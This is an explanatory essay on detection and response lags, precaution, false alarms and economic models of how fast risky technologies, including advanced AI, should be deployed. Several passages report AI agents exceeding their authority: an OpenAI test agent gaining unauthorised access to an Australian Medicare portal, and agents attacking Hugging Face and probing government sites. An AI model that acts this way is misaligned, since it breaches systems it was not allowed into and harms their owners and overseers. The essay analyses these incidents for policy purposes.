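A stopping rule protects people only if someone recognises the danger while stopping still helps, and then stops. Two delays make this harder. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of a harm, or of its cause, to its recognition. The *response lag* is the time from recognition to effective action. A warning can come too late in three ways:

- *The harm is already irreversible.* A lookout sees the iceberg when the ship is too close to turn.
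- *People have already committed money and reputations.* A mayor learns that a half-built dam stands on a fault, after promising voters that it will open in the spring.
- *Nobody believes it.* A night watchman reports smoke in good time, but his manager assumes he is imagining it.

Rampion's warning failed mainly because Sorenson didn't believe it. Nothing irreversible had happened when Rampion first explained the danger, but by the time Sir Charles heard the warning from Rampion himself, the commissioners had voted and the warhead was in place, so changing course would have embarrassed everyone involved. The earthquakes were a different kind of late warning, because they began after the crack had opened. Better instruments might have detected the crack sooner, but they would not have persuaded Sorenson, who had ignored a telephone call.

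### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why warnings so often come after people have committed themselves to a technology. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, a city could have planned around trams instead of cars fairly cheaply in 1900, when nobody could foresee the smog. By 1960 the smog was obvious, but thousands of families had bought houses they could reach only by car.

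Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct later, a quality he called *corrigibility*. He did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Genus and Stirling describe several of his suggestions, such as keeping alternatives available, building systems that tolerate errors, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A country with a hundred small power stations can close a faulty one more easily than a country with two huge ones. This advice helps with ordinary failures but offers little protection if a single small unit can start a catastrophe.

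The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma has been less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but if it emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know its effects. Airlines and nuclear plants can fail in complicated ways, but a fairly small number of skilled operators run them, and engineers can build several layers of protection. The article counts both cases as successes. It finds risks harder to manage when the way they cause harm is newly discovered, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear limits.

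Even the successes often involved delay. Companies put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up. The article acknowledges that late action counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. Its optimism therefore applies least to dangers that are both unfamiliar and irreversible.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans because these gases don't burn and hardly react with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made them dangerous. The gases would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

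The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the gases depleting the ozone layer, but companies went on making them for other uses. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and researchers were still checking them. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely.

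The Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, 13 years after scientists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone but only two years after they reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The CFCs already in the air remained there. CFC-12, a common type, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere on average, so the fraction left after *t* years is roughly e^(−t/100). About 60 percent remains after 50 years, and 37 percent after a century. Scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

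Molina and Rowland were right about the gases, but their theory did not predict the hole over Antarctica. Researchers' models had left out the reactions that cause it, which happen on the surfaces of icy clouds. A government that insisted on knowing where and when the damage would appear before acting would have had to wait until it appeared. Like Rampion, the chemists gave a credible reason for concern without knowing all the causes of the harm.

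### Asbestos

*Twelve late lessons* closes the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards. For each hazard, the agency asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do.

The earliest warning in the asbestos study dates from 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths at one textile factory in 1906. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931. Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

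Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in asbestos fibres. A company that opened a factory in 1930 and checked its workers for this cancer in 1940 would probably have found nothing, however dangerous the dust was. The delay also means that deaths continue for decades after a ban. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The case study cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims.

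The long detection lag explains why people learned about the cancers late, but not why they were slow to respond to workers who were already ill. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, in a later volume, attributes resistance to precaution partly to businesses worried about short-term costs and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Regulators also have reason to hesitate because, as Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, an agency that admits a danger has to act on it and may be criticized for not acting sooner.

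### The Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for temperatures around or below freezing, and no previous launch had been colder than 53°F. The engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal properly. NASA managers challenged the advice in a conference call, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after discussing it among themselves. A joint leaked during the launch, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

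The engineers were right, but the evidence they discussed that evening looked weaker than it was. The group compared only the flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. But the flights without damage had all launched at 66°F or above. Across all flights, seals were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

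The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used this record to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent. Adding the undamaged flights to the same graph was enough to show the pattern, without any new experiment.

The engineers later told the presidential commission that managers had expected them to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Under the normal rule, the unclear evidence would have been a reason to wait for warmer weather.

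### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows similar delays on a much smaller scale. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching public spending on medicines. On June 18, 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

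OpenAI noticed the access in August, during a review of its models' behaviour that it began after a more serious incident in July. It told the government on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company sent the news to a public mailbox for disclosures and said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. Detection therefore took about six to eleven weeks, and telling the government took another 10 to 40 days.

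The government had not detected the access either. Its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to check its facts, but it could have sent a short preliminary notice in August and the details later. The incident should have been a useful early warning, since the harm was small and came before anything worse, but OpenAI found it only because a more serious incident had led it to investigate. Over those 84 days, a developer could also have deployed many more agents.

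### How likely a warning has to be

Waiting for proof can make people act too late, but responding to every rumour would be expensive. A simple rule balances these costs. Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Acting costs *C* for certain, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so people should act when

p > C / L

If acting costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 10,000, it breaks even when the warning has a 1 percent chance of being right. Of 100 such warnings, 99 will be false on average, and responding to all of them costs 10,000 and prevents one loss of 10,000. If each warning has a 3 percent chance of being right, the same spending prevents losses of 30,000 on average, but 97 of the warnings are still false, and people who judged the policy by its false alarms would probably abolish it.

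The rule assumes that acting always prevents the loss. If acting works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. The cost *C* should also include any harm the precaution does, such as the side effects of a vaccine.

Collingridge's dilemma makes both numbers in the rule worse over time. Suppose that ten years later an industry depends on the technology, so stopping costs 1,000 instead of 100. Half of the loss has also become unavoidable, so stopping would prevent only 5,000. The threshold for stopping has therefore risen from 1 to 20 percent. A warning with a 5 percent chance of being right was worth acting on at the start, but after ten years it is worth acting on only if new evidence has made it at least four times as likely to be right. A government may be right to wait for better evidence only if it expects the evidence to improve faster than the threshold rises.

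The Challenger decision was much easier, because waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm. Even if the delay had been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, any chance of disaster above 0.1 percent would have justified waiting. The statisticians' estimate was 13 percent, more than a hundred times that threshold.

### When earlier warnings came to nothing

False alarms may also make people stop listening. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks they often stop for a bad reason. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and feels fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

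The doctor never said that any particular dose would kill the patient, only that it might. Alexander finds the patient's mistake in arguments about whether sending Ukraine more powerful weapons might provoke Russia into using nuclear ones. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2 percent chance of provoking this, another gives it no chance, and the two start out equally likely. After three deliveries without a nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory should fall only slightly:

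0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1) ≈ 48.5 percent

The same formula shows when failed warnings should count heavily. If the first theory had given each delivery a 50 percent chance of provoking an attack, three safe deliveries would reduce the theory's probability to about 11 percent. With a 2 percent chance per delivery, it would take 100 safe deliveries to reduce it to about 12 percent. When warnings fail, people who made confident predictions should therefore lose credibility faster than those who gave small probabilities, though both should lose some.

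In Alexander's drug example, each safe dose also makes the next, higher dose more likely to be lethal, because every drug becomes toxic at some dose and each safe dose rules out one possible limit. This can happen even if the doctor is not sure that the drug is dangerous within the range the patient is trying. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it is harmless up to 1,000 mg. If it isn't, the lethal dose is equally likely to be 100 mg, 200 mg, or any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000. The first dose then has a 5 percent chance of killing the patient. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is lethal anywhere in this range has fallen from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But 1,000 mg is the only lethal dose still possible, so the next dose has a 9 percent chance of killing him, nearly twice the risk of the first. The patient is therefore wrong to think the next dose is safer, even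 though he is right that the doctor's theory looks weaker.

Alexander recognises that this reasoning doesn't apply to every repeated warning. He imagines a pundit who announces before each election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. The danger need not grow with each election, and nothing guarantees that the pundit will eventually be right. People who trusted her should return to their earlier estimate as her predictions fail, especially if she was very confident.

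The absence of harm is also evidence against a warning only if the harm would have appeared by now. Ten years without mesothelioma in an asbestos factory is little reassurance, because the disease takes at least 20 years to develop. When the magma flowed, Rampion accepted that he seemed to have been wrong, although the earthquakes he had predicted had barely had time to start. If the crust had stayed quiet for years and surveys had found no spreading fissures, he should have become much less confident in his prediction.

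Alexander also applies his argument to artificial intelligence. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for very large AI models, some opponents said that earlier fears about smaller models had come to nothing. Alexander replied that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems, for example, so each larger model should be checked again. This is a good reason to run tests, which are fairly cheap, but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe, because an AI system that can do serious damage will not necessarily destroy a society. In the Medicare incident, for example, an agent entered a government system without permission but did little harm. The claim that AI is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually needs a separate argument, and repeated failed predictions should count against it.

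### How many alarms are false?

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. All the case studies in the 2001 *Late Lessons* report were about warnings that governments ignored, so they cannot show how often warnings are wrong. While preparing that report, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 alleged false alarms from books, articles, websites and interviews, then compared each with scientific reviews. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) first reported this analysis.

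They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real. Their list divides the cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
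| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of corn. Ozone loss is also on the list because a 1994 book had called it a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk.

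Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to test the principle against real cases but objected to the criteria, complaining that the review had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The list partly supports him, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators generally recognise as safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

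*The perils of precaution*, a critical article from the advocacy group Scientific Alliance, objects that the review counts a scare as a false alarm only if a government regulated in response. The article wrongly says that the review classified the MMR scare as unsettled, but its objection is reasonable. The MMR scare was false, and it did harm without any regulation because it led some parents to refuse the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense when measuring how often regulators overreact, but not when measuring how often warnings are wrong.

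The definition greatly affects the result. Four out of 88 is about 5 percent. Excluding the 32 unsettled cases and the 13 about partial or competing risks leaves 43. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the total would be 15 out of 43, or about 35 percent. That is probably too high, because some unregulated alarms may have been justified.

Neither figure is a general error rate for warnings. Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers criticising what they saw as exaggerated fears. The review is good evidence that many of their examples were poor, but nobody knows how many other warnings were forgotten because they came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between".

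Acting on a warning can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the flu of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The American government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated about 40 million people. No epidemic followed, and officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

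The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Spending $135 million on a vaccine that could have prevented a similar loss was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5 percent. This leaves out the deaths a pandemic would have caused, which would lower the threshold, and the vaccine's side effects and limited effectiveness, which would raise it. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The mistake may have been to rush the injections, even if making the vaccine was sensible.

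Regulators who followed the threshold rule would expect many false alarms when precautions were cheap and the possible losses were enormous. If the review is right that regulators have had very few, this may be because they usually wait until they are nearly certain of harm.

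## How the pace of deployment limits the testing of safety claims

A late warning is less useful the faster a technology spreads. Suppose Project Inner Space had worked, ten bore holes were in operation, and their number doubled every four months. If engineers took nine months to notice that the bore holes were weakening the crust and another three to stop the drilling, there would be 80 by then. If the number doubled once a year, there would be 20.

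In general, when use doubles every *d* months and the detection and response lags add up to *L* months, use grows before it stops by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The factor depends only on the ratio of the lag, *L*, to the doubling time, *d*, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the speed of growth. It is about 2.8 for both a six-month lag with a four-month doubling time and a 12-month lag with an eight-month doubling time. Companies can offset some fast growth with better monitoring, but not for harms that take decades to appear, such as mesothelioma.

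In the 84 days before OpenAI reported the Medicare incident, its use of agents would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 if it was doubling every four months, or almost sevenfold if it was doubling every month.

### How growth weakens a clean record

Fast growth also makes a clean safety record look better than it is. If a harm takes *L* months to appear, only uses at least *L* months old can have revealed it. If use has long doubled every *d* months, those make up a fraction 2^(−*L*/*d*) of all uses so far. With a 12-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the fraction is one-eighth, so a company that reported eight million uses without this harm would have evidence from only one million.

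The next stage of an expansion can also be too large for the record behind it. By the rule of three, *n* clean trials leave a failure rate of up to about 3/n at the 95 percent limit. If the next stage has 2n trials, that rate would produce

2n × 3/n = 6

failures on average. So after 300 clean trials, a stage of 600 is still compatible with about six failures. The true failure rate may be much lower, but an observer with no prior opinion, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would give the larger stage only a one in three chance of passing without a failure.

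To bring the six down to one, the next stage could be no larger than a third of the record so far. At that rate, the record would take about eight stages to grow tenfold, compared with just over two if each stage were twice the size of the record. If every stage had to last a year for slow harms to appear, tenfold growth would take about eight years instead of a little over two.

All this assumes the product stays the same. A developer who releases a stronger system every four months will have replaced the first one three times by the time a harm with a 12-month delay appears. Users of the third replacement will then be relying on the safety record of a different product.

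### When people can learn without using the technology

Slower growth helps only if people learn something, or protect themselves better, in the extra time. Economists who have modelled this disagree about how fast adoption should be, mainly because they assume different things about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' theorem, that chance falls with each year without a disaster, to about 13 percent after 10 years, 8 percent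 after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology when its extra output now is worth more than the expected loss. This loss is the chance of a disaster in the near future, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the value of everything lost afterwards. Sectors with the least to lose should switch first. In the example, the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output, and half the sectors that have switched are stuck. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

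In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because the damage it can do grows at the same rate as its power. They discount future losses at 4 percent a year. A permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year then has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026)), but one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038)). The technology's benefits also lie mostly in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up little of their total value.

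This effect is strongest when growth is close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the two multiples would be about 29 and 45, and the case for slowing down a better technology would be much weaker. If damages are small compared with what the technology produces, the conclusion reverses and faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The figures of 40 and 60 years only illustrate the argument.

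Their finding that a private company will adopt too early if it bears only part of the damage depends less on these numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the sectors where it could do most harm until the danger looks smaller. A sector can be both very harmful to society and very profitable. They give the example of social media platforms, which might earn money from disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax cannot make such sectors adopt last, because it does not change which companies are most eager to adopt.

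Their model makes the important assumption that whether and when disaster strikes does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so society learns just as quickly by waiting as by adopting the technology widely. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That was true of recombinant DNA but is much less true of self-driving cars.

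### When people can learn only by using it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, an official chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of people using it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

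Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, does damage of 40 if the technology is harmful, and has a 28 percent chance of being harmful. The average result for one period is 10 − 0.28 × 40 = −1.2, so an official who ignored learning would refuse. But if adoption is reversible, the official can stop after one period if harm appears. The second period is then worth 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 on average, and the total is 6. Adopting is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40 percent, instead of 25 percent without learning. (These figures follow from the model's assumptions, because some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic errors.)

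If nobody can reverse the adoption, starting at full scale gives an average of −2.4 over the two periods. Starting with about 43 percent of users gives a gain of 0.3, because the official has some chance of discovering the harm before everyone is committed. Irreversibility can also lead an official who likes the technology to start with fewer users. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, starting at full scale averages 4, but starting with two-thirds of users averages 4.7.

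Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which people can discover the harm without adopting the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period.

| | People learn only through use | People can learn in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible, and the technology looks worthwhile | Slower | Slower |
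| Adoption is irreversible, and the technology looks too risky | Sometimes faster | No change |

The first row gives the best argument for rapid deployment, and Gans gives a good reason to think it sometimes applies. Laboratory tests can reveal a product's direct effects, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour in response. For example, chatbots may make school assessment harder at first but later give students better individual help, and a short trial might show only the first effect.

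But this model leaves out the detection lag, because it assumes harm appears before the next decision. Suppose there are three periods, adoption is reversible, and finding out whether the technology is harmful takes an extra period. With a 28 percent chance of harm, adopting in the first two periods and then deciding gives an average payoff of −1.2 − 1.2 + 7.2 = 4.8. Adopting in the first period, stopping for the second and then deciding gives −1.2 + 0 + 7.2 = 6. The official therefore does better by running the trial and waiting for the result than by continuing in the meantime.

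The assumption that damage is proportional to use fits job losses or misinformation better than a catastrophe that a small trial could set off. Learning by doing is a good reason to deploy a technology quickly when its effects appear soon and people can undo them.

### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. A company decides how far to expand it at each date, and a regulator decides what rules to impose. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither knows which, though the company may know more than the regulator. The company also gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly.

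They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may expand by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, and revises it as information arrives. For example, she might allow 20 boreholes in the first year. If the instruments detect nothing unusual, the cap could rise to 40 in the second year. If they record unexplained tremors, it could stay at 20 until geologists explain them.

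Koh and Sanguanmoo first prove that no other rule, including taxes and a fixed ceiling, offers a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, across every way the company might learn and every degree to which its interests might differ from society's. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than choose the path of expansion herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. If a company this keen on the technology expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably has bad news or expects to learn something soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society is never worse off on average when this happens.

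The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A regulator might announce strict limits and abandon them once the company has built its plants, and a company that expected this would largely ignore the announcement. A rule is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot replace the rest of it with something that is never worse and sometimes better. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows how a safety rule can fail when following it no longer suits its makers.

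Both theorems assume that the company can never scale the technology back. This gives going slowly the option value discussed earlier, because a company with 20 bore holes can stop there, but one with 80 can't go back to 20. The assumption fits an organism that has spread in the wild or a computer program that anyone can copy. It fits cars and medicines less well, because regulators can withdraw them. A speed limit designed for an irreversible technology would be too strict for cars and medicines.

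The guarantee protects the regulator only against not knowing what the company has learned or wants. She still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of how bad the harm would be, so the speed limit does not solve the problem of Knightian uncertainty or unknown unknowns. The speed limit's most useful feature in practice is that the next stage depends on what people have learned, whereas a schedule of fixed dates would allow 40 bore holes in the second year even if nobody had checked the instrument readings.

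### Risks that slowing down does not reduce

Going slowly can make some dangers worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper on advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of hazard rate (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet). *State hazard* comes from operating a system of a given ability, and it adds up for every month the system runs. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties are unknown, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

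Suppose an existing system carries a hazard of 1 percent for each month it is in use (a state hazard), and advancing to the next system adds a one-time hazard of 10 percent (a step hazard). If the advance takes 10 months, the total is 20 percent. If it takes 20 months, the total is 30 percent, because the existing system is in use for longer and the step hazard is unchanged. Slowing down lowers the total only if people use the time to make the systems safer. If safety research halves the hazards on average over the 20 months, the total is 15 percent.

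Gan multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge, so each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger of every later system. He then applies the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If developers go at full speed, the chance of losing control of AI during those 18 months is 75 percent. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

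In the policy that Gan calls *learn-then-replay*, developers stop advancing for a year and put all their computing power into safety research. Then they follow the original path, 12 months late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so they can do the same research on new abilities with one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent.

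To allow for some bad luck, the 8 percent is calculated with safety research only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario, while the 75 percent is calculated with full productivity. With full productivity in both cases, the chance falls from 75 to 2 percent. Under the policy, customers receive nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If regulators could be sure of full productivity, they could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which would reduce the customers' loss to 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent.

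These results depend on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan asks what productivity would be needed to keep the risk for the whole industry below about 4.9 percent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year:

1. The last system in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so researchers must halve its danger nearly six times.
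2. At full productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or at least 17.2 months in total.
3. The developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If productivity is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 57 percent of the assumed level, no policy can meet both limits.

Learn-then-replay needs 69 percent, and Gan leaves open whether another policy would work between 57 and 69 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, one proposed limit on research computing would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would operate for longer.

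The inputs are forecasters' judgments. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's opinion that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. He notes that other forecasters give much lower risks, including a median of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. A lower starting risk would not change the required productivity in his model, because he lowers the permitted monthly risk in proportion. The figures of 75 and 8 percent therefore follow from one group's opinions and are not evidence that those opinions are right.

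The model is more useful for showing when a pause would help. A year's pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent because the knowledge gained protects every later system. If stronger systems made safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to pause would be just after the ninth month. But waiting until then would lower the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. After about 16 months, a pause with only the usual amount of safety research would do more harm than good, since a very dangerous system would already be running and little development would be left to protect.

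### The cost of delaying superintelligence

Delay can do much more harm than depriving people of services. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which will kill everyone now alive unless somebody finds a cure. He asks what would be best for existing people and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

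Suppose, using invented numbers, that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that successful superintelligence would give them 1,000. Compared with never developing it, going ahead raises their average life expectancy if the chance of success is above 4 percent, so they could accept a chance of almost 96 percent that everyone dies.

The answer is very different if the alternative is to develop the technology a little later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of a population of eight billion. A one-year delay would deny them the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.75 percent of its current value. If that chance is 75 percent, the delay has to add about 0.6 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, the early pause raises the chance from 25 to 85 percent, which would justify a delay of far more than a year.

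Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to delay for decades without learning anything, but it does not rule out a productive pause, which his own models often favour. He recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", according to the summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This plan makes sense if researchers learn much more from a nearly finished system than from an earlier one, but it is dangerous if developers cannot stop at that point or if the system is already a threat while they study it.

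In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion is that a gamble with a good average outcome can still be terrible. Most people would not agree to a 96 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for a 4 percent chance of living for a thousand years, and nobody has asked them. The calculation also leaves out people who have not been born. In his introductory note, Bostrom says that he set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, and that deciding on the best timing overall would require considering other factors too.

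### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, quoted by Gans, demanded that they use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. By 2026, some laboratory leaders were also asking for a slower pace.

In August, the AI Futures Project published several options for the United States. As Gan describes them, they include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that developers may use only models several months old for their research. Another is a cap on each company's risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. The cap comes closest to an adaptive speed limit because it tightens or loosens with the evidence. But assessors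 would have to measure a monthly risk of 1 percent, which is hard for an event that has never happened.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers a year or two to test systems, study what happens inside them, and work on making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and said his company would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

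OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

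These pauses show that a leading company can stop after a warning, even in a competitive market. But two weeks is a short time to look for problems. OpenAI had taken at least six weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion, so a similar one on the first day of a two-week pause might have gone unnoticed until weeks after training resumed. The September pause was better designed in this respect because its end depended on safeguards rather than a date, though OpenAI would still decide for itself when those safeguards were good enough.

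Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay is evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves, but not that they wait long enough, since a company that bears only part of the possible damage has less reason to wait than everyone else has.

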